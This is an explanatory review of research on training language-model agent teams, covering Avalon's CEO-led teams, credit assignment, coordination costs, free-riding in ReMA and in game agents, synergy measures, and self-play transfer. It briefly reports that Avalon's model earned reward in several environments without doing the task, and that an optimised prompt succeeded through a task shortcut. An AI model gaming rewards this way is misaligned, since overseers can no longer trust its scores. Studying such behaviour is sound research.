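The trained model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. One agent, the CEO, reads the task and decides how many specialists to hire, what role each has and which tools each can call. It also writes the role descriptions that go into their prompts. All the agents share one set of weights, so a "Quantitative Analyst" and a "Data Engineer" differ only in their role, their information and, if the CEO chooses, their tools.

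Each task allows at most eight specialists, and the CEO can fire and replace them along the way. The specialists work in a shared file system and normally stay until the task ends, so they can build on one another's work.

The agents communicate through a message board divided into channels, like the office program Slack. An agent can choose to receive every post in a channel, only short previews, or nothing, because each post takes up room in its context, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Agents can also message one another directly, store longer documents in an archive, and read a teammate's complete record, including its reasoning. An agent sees new messages at the start of its next turn, so they never interrupt it.

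### One score for up to nine agents

The team's reward is the sum of everything its members earn:

Rᵢ = Σₖ Σₜ rᵢ,ₖ,ₜ

Here rᵢ,ₖ,ₜ is the reward that agent k earned at token t of rollout i. Agents earn reward on particular tool calls, such as submitting a program for testing, so most of these terms are zero. For most tasks, training compares 16 rollouts of the same task, as in GRPO, and assigns the resulting advantage to every token that any agent wrote. For tasks that involve building up money, a different formula penalises near-ruin more heavily.

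As in MAGRPO, an idle specialist gets full credit when its team does well. But MAGRPO trained two agents that wrote short functions, while Avalon's teams have up to nine members and work for hours, which should make it much harder to detect whether any one action helped. Zarov and colleagues addressed this by using many rollouts per training step, from 3,200 at first (200 tasks with 16 rollouts each) to as many as 14,400 later (900 tasks). They doubt that this would be enough for hundreds of agents, because long episodes, large teams and a wide mix of tasks all add noise to the update.

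A shared reward also gives a model no reason to work in parallel if a lone agent can earn the same total by working longer. Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each rollout at a time limit and counted only what the team had earned by then. The limit rose from two hours at the start of training to just over five at the end, and in a typical step, between 35% and 50% of rollouts reached it. This method works for tasks where partial progress can be scored, such as by the share of tests passed. If a lone agent passes 40% of the tests before the deadline and a team passes 60%, the team earns more.

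The team also lost reward for malformed or failed tool calls and for each place the CEO left unfilled. A fifth of the rollouts used a single agent, and the rest used teams.

Zarov and colleagues started with a base model from NVIDIA and trained it to imitate 38,374 examples produced by another language model, GLM-5.2. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 147 environments, which are collections of tasks with their own tools and scoring. Of these, 48 cover software, 22 cover science and education, and 21 cover finance, while the others range from healthcare to games. The researchers sampled more often from environments in which scores were changing fastest. They also had to repair many environments during the run because the model could earn reward in them without doing the task.

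### How the teams changed

| Measure | Early in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Lead roles among hires, software-building tasks | About 1% | 11% |
| Opening plans that divide the program by component | 71% | 36% |
| Opening plans with one main builder, supported by testing and review | 22% | 49% |
| Rollouts with at least one peer review | 40% | 67% |
| Reviewing roles among hires | 13% | 26% |
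| Team rollouts in which a specialist plans or offers to help another | 10% | Nearly 60% |

In early teams, every specialist reported to the CEO. For the first 80 steps, lead roles stayed at about 1% of hires in the 15 environments where teams build software from scratch. After that, CEOs increasingly hired a Lead Engineer, who became the centre of the team. Other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as one another's and sent it 3.3 times as many messages. The CEO read the lead's record 25 times as often as the other specialists' records.

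The lead was more a builder than a manager. It made twice as many work-producing tool calls as other specialists did, and only 6.5% of its calls were for coordination, compared with 31% of theirs. On a task to write a chess engine, the lead reported that 1,150 of 1,270 tests passed and listed which teammate was handling each remaining group of failures. Zarov and colleagues compare this to the "surgical team" that Fred Brooks described for software projects, in which one programmer does the central work and the others support it. The change in opening plans fits this description, since fewer CEOs divided the program into parts and more had one agent build it.

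The researchers defined a peer review as a message that evaluates a teammate's work and gives a verdict, and they used a language model to find such messages. Some reviews were very good. In a mathematics task, one proof relied on the claim that however you colour the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours, two different numbers and their sum will share a colour. A specialist hired as a critic refuted this by colouring 1, 2 and 4 red and 3 and 5 blue. The team submitted a different proof and got full marks. Other reviews were wrong. In a chemistry task, one agent correctly described a ring of four carbon atoms, and a teammate told it that the ring had three.

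### What does coordination cost?

Suppose each communication link takes up a fraction c of an agent's working time. If all n agents talk to one another, each has n − 1 links, so the share of time spent on coordination is

u = c(n − 1)

and it grows without limit as the team does. A hierarchy in which each agent reports to one other has only n − 1 links in total. Each link occupies two agents, so the average agent has 2(n − 1)/n links, which is always less than two, and

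u = 2c(n − 1)/n

The measured share of working time spent on coordination rose from 12% with a limit of one specialist to 30% with a limit of eight. The hierarchy formula fits this curve well, with c at about 0.16, while the formula for a fully connected team fits worse than a flat line. The fit depends partly on counting use of the archive as coordination. In larger teams, specialists spent much more time coordinating with one another than with the CEO, so the teams were not pure hierarchies.

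Teams that hardly coordinated scored below average for their task, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. Teams with a limit of five to eight specialists did best when they spent 15–20% of their time on coordination. The average team with a limit of eight spent well above that, although harder tasks may require more coordination.

Each extra specialist also added less code than the one before. Lines written grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks and 0.31 for tasks with a fixed specification, which makes sense because a fixed specification limits how much there is to write. The formula leaves out the CEO, which makes the growth look slower than it is. Even if every agent, including the CEO, wrote the same amount, the exponent would be only about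 0.73.

### Did these habits emerge?

Lead roles, central builders, reviews and offers of help meet the looser definition of emergence, because the reward had no term for them. Hiring did not emerge, because the reward penalised unused places. The CEO's position did not emerge either, since the designers created it and told the CEO to plan a team.

The hiring penalty may still have encouraged some of them indirectly. A CEO that must fill eight places on a task with enough work for three has to give the other five something to do, and checking the work is an obvious choice.

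The longer time limit is another possible cause. The average rollout lasted 1.3 hours at the start of training and 2.5 hours at the end, and a longer rollout has more chances to contain a review. Suppose reviews occurred at a constant rate and 40% of 1.3-hour rollouts contained at least one. The share of 2.5-hour rollouts with at least one would then be

1 − 0.6^(2.5/1.3) ≈ 63%

which is close to the 67% that Zarov and colleagues found. The increase from 40% to 67% is therefore weak evidence that agents became keener to review. The number of tokens spent on reviews per hour is better evidence, and it roughly tripled, from 900 to 2,900. The same calculation for offers of help gives an increase from 10% to only 18%, so longer rollouts can't explain most of the rise towards 60%.

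Tests on tasks outside the training set show that the model itself had changed. These tests used the same tasks and a 12-hour limit throughout, so a longer time limit or a changed mix of tasks cannot be the whole explanation. On three software and engineering benchmarks, the share of plans that divided the work by component fell from 62% to 17%. On one of them, EdgeBench, the share of hires with "lead" in their job title rose from about 2% to 8.2%.

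It is harder to tell whether training created these habits or brought out ones the model already had. The model's pretraining data described companies with lead engineers and code reviews, and the model had learned to imitate GLM-5.2 before it received any reward. Reviews already appeared in 40% of early rollouts. Lead roles are more likely to have come from training, since they were rare for 80 steps and then spread, but the idea was already in the pretraining data.

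Models can also form hierarchies without being trained as a team for the task. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic reported that a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5, given only messaging tools, settled into two tiers when they had to write mathematics in a form that a computer can check. About a dozen agents became intermediate leaders. The same model formed no hierarchy on a task about a knowledge base. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol trying to build a thriving civilisation in the video game Minecraft. They formed a hierarchy based on the order of their directory. Ada, the first agent listed, became the leader, and the others asked it for approval. That order had nothing to do with ability, so a hierarchy alone doesn't show that agents have found a good way to work.

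A habit can also spread during training without being useful, because every token from a successful team gets the same credit. Avalon's agents could react to posts with emoji, and the number of thumbs-up reactions rose from about 0.5 per rollout to about 8. The agents may have used them to acknowledge messages, but the increase doesn't show that the reactions contributed to the team's success. Offers of help also increased, but cooperation declined in some separate games that the researchers used as tests, so the agents didn't become more cooperative in general.

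### Do the teams score higher?

Zarov and colleagues compared six ways of using the same trained weights. The first four were a single agent and teams with up to two, four and eight specialists. The fifth was a single agent that could not submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the team with up to eight specialists. In the sixth, eight agents attempted the task independently, then another copy of the model read all the attempts and chose one. The last two are important controls because a team might do better only because it writes more or gets more attempts.

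| Benchmark | One agent | Team of 2 | Team of 4 | Team of 8 | One agent, equal tokens | Eight independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Hard-to-find facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
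| Finance (FrontierFinance) | 38.1 | 42.9 | 42.4 | 42.5 | 43.7 | 41.7 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 49.4 | 50.3 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Repairing software (hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 52.2 | 56.7 | 57.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.5 |

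The team sizes leave out the CEO, and the last row averages all 14 benchmarks on which the researchers ran all six versions.

The team of eight beat the ordinary single agent by about four points on average, but it beat the agent with equal tokens by only 0.4 points and the eight independent agents by 0.8. Most of the team's gain therefore comes from doing more work, however it is organised. Zarov and colleagues calculate that the agent with equal tokens recovered about four-fifths of the gain, but they counted only the 11 benchmarks on which the team beat the ordinary single agent, which favours the team. Over all 14 benchmarks, the share is about nine-tenths.

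Whether the team or the independent agents did better depended on the kind of task, which the averages don't show. On JobBench, the team scored 11.8 points more than the independent agents. A professional assignment has several parts, so one attempt that divides the work well is more useful than eight complete attempts. On BrowseComp-Internal, the independent agents scored 7.8 points more than the team. Its questions have short answers that are hard to find but easy to recognise, so making eight separate attempts helps.

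Adding specialists did not always improve results. The team of four had the highest average score, and on the proofs it scored six points more than the team of eight. In a simulated season of sports betting, a single agent lost about 4% of its money and the team of eight lost 23%, although that benchmark had only two tasks.

Coding was the weakest area for large teams. The team of eight did worse than a single agent on both coding benchmarks in the table. On the 51 software-repair tasks, the single agent solved 14, the team of two solved 18 and the team of eight solved 12. On the 89 command-line tasks, the single agent solved 43 and the team of eight solved 37. The evidence for a real loss is weak, because the software-repair benchmark had so few tasks and each version attempted them only once. On a third coding benchmark, which involved rebuilding whole programs, teams of every size did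 about the same as a single agent.

These results make the changes in team structure harder to interpret. Lead engineers and central builders spread most clearly in software tasks, where teams benefited least. These roles may have made teams better than earlier teams without making them better than one agent. Zarov and colleagues say it remains unresolved how much each change contributed to performance.

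### The same set-up without team training

Giving a model the CEO's tools is not enough to make it benefit from a team. Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same set-up without training them for it: Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model as Avalon, and Inkling Small, a larger model. Each did worse as a team of eight than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by an average of 2.7 points for Nemotron and 5.2 for Inkling. Avalon did better as a team on 12 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 points.

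Avalon therefore gained something from training that the others lacked. It could be skill at dividing work, or just familiarity with about two dozen unusual tools for hiring, posting and archiving. Zarov and colleagues accept that the other models may have struggled with the tools rather than with teamwork. A better test would compare the gap between Avalon's team and single-agent scores before and after reinforcement learning. They report that Avalon's average over 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, but that average combines single-agent scores with those of all three team sizes, so it can't show whether the benefit of having a team grew.

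### How much time does a team save?

Speed is the stronger case for Avalon's teams. To compare times fairly, Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each task would take if every agent read 15,000 tokens a second and wrote 50, instead of using the clock on their own busy computers. They then added the measured time of tool calls. Each agent has its own clock. When an agent receives a message, its clock moves forward to the time the message was sent, unless the clock is already later. The task's time is the final reading of the last clock to stop.

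Suppose each agent writes 50 tokens per second. A CEO agent writes a 3,000-token plan in 60 seconds, then hires two specialists, which work at the same time. One writes 6,000 tokens in 120 seconds and the other writes 9,000 in 180. The CEO waits for both, then writes a 2,000-token answer in 40 seconds. Ignoring the time spent reading and using tools, the task takes 60 + 180 + 40 = 280 seconds. A single agent writing the same 20,000 tokens would take 400 seconds.

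Across 12 benchmarks, the single agent with the same number of tokens as the team of eight took about three times as long. An olympiad proof took it 132 minutes, compared with 48 for the team. The eight independent agents also worked in parallel but took about 1.8 times as long as the team, because the selector had to wait for the slowest attempt and then read all eight.

The factor of three compares how long the team and the single agent with equal tokens took to write the same number of tokens, not how long each needed to reach its score. That single agent had to keep writing even if its answer had stopped improving. An ordinary single agent finished sooner than the team on most benchmarks, but with a lower average score. On 11 of the 12 benchmarks, the team wrote between four and eight times as many tokens as the ordinary agent and took between 0.7 and 2.6 times as long. The calculation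 also assumes there is enough hardware to run eight agents at once without slowing any of them down.

Two other experiments avoid the problem of forced writing. In one, a single agent and a team had the same fixed time to research a report, and the team's CEO then wrote it up without a time limit. The team did worse than the single agent with 3 minutes, when planning and hiring took much of the time, and better with 5, 10 or 20 minutes. This supports the claim that teams use limited time well, at least for research that is easy to divide.

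The other experiment used EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to 12 hours. The researchers tracked the best score so far in 784 runs. The single agent led for about the first 24 minutes, and then the teams of two and four moved ahead. After 12 hours, the team of two had 19.2 points and the team of four had 19.8, compared with 18.5 for the single agent and 18.1 for the team of eight. Teams therefore helped only slightly, if at all, on the longest tasks, where one would expect them to help most.

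### Would a single agent have learned as much?

All of these comparisons use weights trained on about 90% team tokens, so Avalon's single agent may be weaker than one trained alone with the same computing power. It still beat the single-agent version of Nemotron 3 Super on 17 of 18 benchmarks. Zarov and colleagues lacked the resources to train a single-agent model on the same environments with the same computing power, which they list as a limitation.

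Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s^3*, ran that kind of comparison on a much smaller scale. Their teams have no CEO and no roles. Each of four identical agents works on its own copy of a task and decides for itself when to send or read messages. The team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25u)

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the right answer and 0 otherwise, and u is the share of its token allowance that the team used. A successful team that used half its allowance earns 0.875. The control was a single agent trained alone on the same problems, with the same number of attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent. At test time, several independent copies of it attempted each problem, and one success was enough.

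The experiment used two tasks, one that gets harder with more agents and one that gets easier. In the first, each agent knows one number and the team has to list them all in order. If an agent in a team of N receives each teammate's number with probability q, it gets all of them with probability q^(N−1). With q at 0.9, that is 73% for a team of 4 and 21% for a team of 16. In the second, the agents search a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. If one agent succeeds with probability p, at least one of N independent agents succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.1, that is 34% for 4 agents and 81% for 16, so independent search becomes harder to beat as the number of agents grows.

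On the first task, the trained teams solved more than 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative when teams were twice as large as in training. On the second, communication cut repeated exploration by nearly half, and the teams beat independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. These gains come from coordination rather than extra attempts or training, whereas the Avalon comparisons cannot establish that coordination was the cause.

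However, the models were tiny, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks were artificial. In the first task, the prompt told the agents what to share and gave examples of the calls, so they learned to follow a procedure reliably but did not have to discover it. Without messages, an agent could solve that task only by guessing. The 9.4-point gain in the maze is therefore a better guide to what learned communication adds when each agent could also succeed alone.

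## Does a higher team reward mean that the agents cooperate?

A team's reward can rise because its members have learned to work together, or because one of them has learned to do the whole task. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) used one method to train teams in three simple video games, then looked at what each agent did. They found a clear division of labour, a pair that barely cooperated, and a team whose behaviour had changed more than its reward indicated.

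### A menu drafted by a larger model

The agents were language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Each had its own adapter and learned from the team's total score, as in MAGRPO.

Models this small could not play the games with raw controls such as "turn left" or "fire". In a game called Cleanup, agents wash dirt out of a river with a beam. The prompt told one untrained agent that it was facing west and that the dirt lay to the north, but it fired west, into the sand. Across 5,250 decisions, the untrained agents fired the beam 95.8% of the time and never turned. Training with the raw controls didn't help, because the attempts kept earning zero and gave GRPO no successes to reinforce. The share of decisions to fire rose to 98.4%.

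Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of short actions, such as eating a particular apple or cleaning a particular patch of dirt. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model, read each game's source code and wrote the actions, along with code to check whether each one had worked. A program then played at random and recorded the failures. The menu left out an action in any circumstance where it had failed at least five times and never succeeded, such as "start cooking" when the pot was empty. During play, an agent only picks a letter from the menu, and another program works out the route and the moves.

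The agents therefore did not invent the skills of cleaning, harvesting or serving soup. What could emerge was who did which job, and when. The menu also accounts for some of the improvement, as these averages over 20 episodes with Qwen3-4B show:

| Version | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (soups) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, raw controls | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, menu | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
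| Trained, menu, one shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
| Trained, written commands, private adapters | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Trained, menu, private adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

In Commons Harvest, the menu alone produced most of the increase in score. Each trained version in the table comes from a single training run that used an earlier menu, whose filters the researchers had picked by hand. The full method also worked with three other models, each tested over five runs, though the Cleanup results varied widely, with one model averaging 106 apples with a standard deviation of 51.

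### Cleaners and eaters

In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard, and apples grow only while the river is clean enough. The team scores a point for each apple an agent eats and nothing for cleaning. Nobody assigned roles, but after training, three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and the seventh barely moved. This division of labour counts as emergent in the looser sense.

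Here all seven agents received the team's total, so a cleaner earned as much as an eater and sacrificed nothing by cleaning. In the original game, by contrast, agents keep the points for their own apples, so an agent that cleans gives up points to help the others.

The evidence for the roles is also weak, because Mao and Perrault checked them in only one training run. They report 57 to 60 apples for each of the three eaters, or at least 171 in total. The team's average was 93, so those counts can't be typical of an episode.

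With one shared adapter, the team collected 0.10 apples instead of 93.25. During training, it sometimes reached about 55 apples and then fell back. Mao and Perrault think the team did so poorly because cleaning and eating pull the same weights in different directions, so all seven agents end up behaving alike. But shared weights do not always prevent specialisation. Avalon's agents also shared weights and took on different roles, although the CEO had written each one a different role description.

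Private adapters were not enough either. When agents had to write out their commands instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode.

### A kitchen that one cook can run

In Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, cook them, and plate and serve the soup. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, each cook can reach everything needed to make and serve soup alone. The trained pair served 6.80 soups per episode. One agent chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also handled the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Neither agent left anything on the counter for its partner.

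Mao and Perrault then ran each agent by itself. One served 4 soups and the other served 2, so both had learned the whole task. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, and conclude that the two agents cooperate less than their reward suggests.

That description may go too far. If the second agent contributed nothing, the pair should serve about 4 soups, as the better agent does alone. The pair served 6.8, close to the sum of the two solo scores, which is what we would expect if the agents worked in parallel. They may also have helped each other in a way that the researchers' check missed. Both can reach the same pots, so one can fill a pot and the other can serve from it without putting anything on the counter. Alternatively, the solo scores may understate what each agent can do alone, because the agents had trained only with a partner present.

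In a second layout, Forced Coordination, one side of the counter has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so the agents can serve soup only by passing ingredients across. The untrained pair served none and the trained pair served 7.57, which shows that the trained agents had learned to hand over ingredients when the task required it. Each trained agent served none when alone, but this adds no evidence because the layout makes it impossible for one agent to serve soup.

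### When waiting is useful

In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches. Apples grow back only on a patch that still has at least one, so agents destroy a patch when they eat its last apple. Untrained agents using the menu had destroyed all six patches by about step 200 of 400. Trained agents kept an average of about two and a half patches alive until the end. Roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited.

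Mao and Perrault call the reward nearly flat, although it rose 28%, from 76.7 apples to 98.3. The reward does understate the change in behaviour, because the episode stops at step 400 and the surviving patches would have kept producing apples after that.

The waiting agents here behave much like the waiting cook, but their waiting saves apples, while the cook's may waste a worker. We therefore can't tell restraint from free-riding by counting idle actions. A better test would be to make the idle agents act and measure whether the team's result goes up or down.

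### A silent partner in mathematics

Free-riding also appears in teams whose agents only exchange messages. ReMA, a training method from Wan and colleagues, trains two agents to solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A planner decides what to do next and a reasoner does the calculation. They share weights and differ only in their role prompts. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trained reasoner often sent a blank reply or copied the planner.

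One problem asked for the number of ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner did the calculation itself, overlooked the second E and got 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent an empty reply, the planner declared the discussion finished, and the reasoner submitted 2,520. The right answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A partner that had counted the letters could have caught the mistake.

To measure how much each agent mattered, Zhang and colleagues estimated the causal influence of its messages. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. The researchers blocked attention to one message and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without it. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

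D = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability of output x when the model can use the message, and q(x) is its probability when the model can't. Suppose the model gives the answer 1,260 a probability of 0.9 and the answer 2,520 a probability of 0.1 with the message, and gives each answer 0.5 without it. Then D = 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37. For a blank message, D should be close to zero.

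Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, went from 75.0% to 74.4%. Zhang and colleagues present this as a drop in performance, but it amounts to three problems. Averages over seven benchmarks are more informative:

| Model size | Pair, untrained | Pair, ReMA | Single agent, GRPO | Pair, Dr. MAMR |
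|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 30.6 | 42.6 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| 7B | 50.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| 14B | 55.4 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 62.5 |

The last column shows the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose. ReMA raised the pair's average at every model size, but never to the level of a single trained agent. With the 7B model, the score rose while one of the two agents almost stopped contributing.

### Why the reasoner went quiet

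A shared advantage can reinforce idling by chance, but Zhang and colleagues also point to ReMA's formula as a cause, because it divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If one successful attempt takes two turns and another takes four, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Consistent with this explanation, attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average in the first 20 training steps.

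Zhang and colleagues' formula implies that the division penalises short failed attempts more heavily per turn, although they say it spares them. Each turn of a failed two-turn attempt gets twice the penalty of each turn in a failed four-turn attempt. The division therefore favours silence only if silent attempts succeed often enough, which is plausible when the planner can solve many problems alone.

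Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and gives each message its own advantage:

A_message = A + 0.1C + 0.1R

A is the usual advantage, computed from the final answer. C is the message's influence on the next message, averaged with the influence of similar messages in other attempts so that the estimate depends less on wording. As printed, the formula for C gives influential messages a lower value, which would discourage them. The formula is probably misprinted, since influence rose during training.

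R concerns restarts, in which the reasoner discards its earlier work and begins again. This helps when it has committed to a wrong start. A restart earns reward if hiding the earlier work makes the model more confident in a right final answer or less confident in a wrong one. The researchers first trained the model on examples of restarting that they had made with GPT-4o, so the behavior is not emergent.

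On four benchmarks with the 7B model, the full method averaged 50.0. The average was 45.0 with the division by turns put back, 43.6 without the influence term and 47.2 without restarts. Two of these benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so the order of the three altered versions is uncertain.

Both agents' influence grew under Dr. MAMR, but the method rewards influence, so this is not independent evidence of cooperation. The higher accuracy is better evidence. Influence is also different from usefulness, since the planner's miscount of the letters in ELLIPSE strongly influenced the final answer.

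*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) directly rewards each agent for its usefulness to the team. It credits each agent with the difference between the team's result and the result when that agent is removed. This often improved mathematical reasoning in a team where one agent thinks and the other solves, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

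### Coordination beyond chance

Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages, which makes individual contributions harder to see. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied this with a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

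Suppose ten agents must guess numbers that add up to 87. If they all guess 8, the sum is 80, and if they all guess 9, it is 90. Identical agents will go back and forth between the two forever. The group can succeed only if its members differ, for example if seven guess 9 and three guess 8.

Riedl's test uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The information that two agents' behaviour gives about an outcome has four parts:

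I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Information is redundant if either agent alone provides it, and synergistic if it is available only from both together. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed and Y is whether they match. One coin alone gives no information about Y, but both together determine it, so the one bit of information about Y is entirely synergistic. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes synergy as the criterion for calling a group's behaviour emergent.

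One of Riedl's tests measures how much synergy each pair of agents' guesses carries about the pair's next guesses. Another compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

V is the group's error, and Xₖ is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. S is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions added together. This sum counts overlapping information more than once, so redundancy can make S negative even when there is synergy.

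Short games can produce positive values by accident, so Riedl compared the real games with shuffled copies. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the group's total the same but removes any lasting roles. The other puts two-round blocks of the game in random order, which destroys longer patterns. This second shuffle also disrupts each agent's own responses to feedback, so a real game can score higher than this control even if its agents never adapted to one another. Riedl therefore also simulated agents that follow a fixed search rule without coordinating, and looked for synergy in the part of the data that the simulated agents' behaviour could not explain.

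The main experiment had 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. A third received only the rules and a search strategy, a third also received personas, and a third received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess. In the test on pairs, 37%, 44% and 18% of the groups, respectively, showed significant synergy, compared with about 5% expected by chance. In the test on whole groups, only 3.5% did, which is below chance, so that result depends on pooling all the groups.

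The overall finding of synergy held up in most of Riedl's checks, but it is less clear which prompt produced the most, because the ranking depends on the method. In the simpler analysis, the groups told to think about others showed the least synergy between pairs. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and used the simulated agents as the baseline, they were the only groups that showed any.

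The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both different contributions and a common aim. Results with a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, fit that view. Its agents behaved differently from one another in 80% to 92% of groups, depending on the condition, but the groups solved only 6% to 14% of the games.

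Riedl changed only the prompts and trained nothing, so the experiment can't show whether training creates coordination. The third prompt also asked agents to adjust their guesses to complement the group, so any coordination it produced was instructed, even if it was synergistic.

### What each measure can show

A count of hand-offs is easier to interpret than synergy, if it covers every way of helping. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod et al., 2025) counts pairs of actions in which one agent creates a condition that its partner's later action needs. Putting an onion on the counter counts if the partner picks it up and it ends up in a finished soup, but passing it back and forth does not. The paper applied this count to trained agents playing Overcooked with human partners and found that teams could earn high rewards even when teammates depended little on each other. The same count could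 show whether Mao and Perrault's two cooks helped each other through the shared pots.

Preventing agents from helping each other is a more direct test, but it can put them in a situation they never trained for. Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate team without messaging.

A team can also learn to succeed without the help that researchers meant to study. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) describes a game in which each agent has to avoid one dangerous option that only its partner can uncover. To uncover it, the partner has to give up a reward and pay a fee. After an automatic method rewrote the prompt for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the game score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid to help fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

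In the game, the option with the highest visible value was always the dangerous one, and the new prompt relied on this pattern. When Malenfant removed the pattern without changing the prompt, success fell to 12.5%, and it fell to zero when the lowest-valued option became the dangerous one. Neither the team's score nor a solo test would have shown how the agents were succeeding.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
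|---|---|---|
| Solo test | An agent can do the task without its partner | Whether the partner helps when it is there |
| Removing an agent or its messages | The result depends on that agent or those messages | Whether the others fail only because the situation is new to them |
| Counting hand-offs | One agent's action made another's possible | Whether the help was worth the effort, and help that the count does not cover |
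| Causal influence | A message changed what the model wrote next | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Synergy | Agents' joint behaviour carries information that no single agent's does | Whether the team succeeds, and whether training or a prompt is responsible |
| Changing a regularity in the task | The team relied on that regularity | Other shortcuts that nobody thought to test |

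## Do skills learned in self-play or team training carry over to new settings?

Malenfant's agents succeeded every time until he removed a pattern they had relied on, so even agents with a perfect score may fail when the task changes slightly. Other researchers have tested larger changes. Some train a model on games and then give it mathematics problems or new teammates. Others test whether a model that cooperates or behaves safely in one setting still does so in another.

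### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

Besides tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, *SPIRAL* trained models on a simple negotiation game. A player earns 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nothing before the game ends. The baseline for each role, b, is a running average of what that role has earned in that game:

b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

R is the reward, A is the advantage, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly the average changes. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 70% of games and loses 30%. Its average reward is 0.4, and the second player's is −0.4. A win then has an advantage of +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second, who is less likely to win. A loss has an advantage of −1.4 for the first player and −0.6 for the second.

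Without separate averages, the model's reasoning before its moves gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its accuracy on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With separate averages, accuracy rose from 40% to 47%.

The main test used eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which resembles the games. The table shows average scores. The middle column is for models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

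| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not learned to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The other two models gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the base models' gains may come from learning to work through a problem and state an answer properly, which ordinary training also teaches.

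Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six kinds of game, three of which were not used in self-play training. Self-play raised that to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without the game training won 57.6%. At tic-tac-toe, the base model won less often than a program making random moves, so it probably lost partly because it failed to play properly at all.
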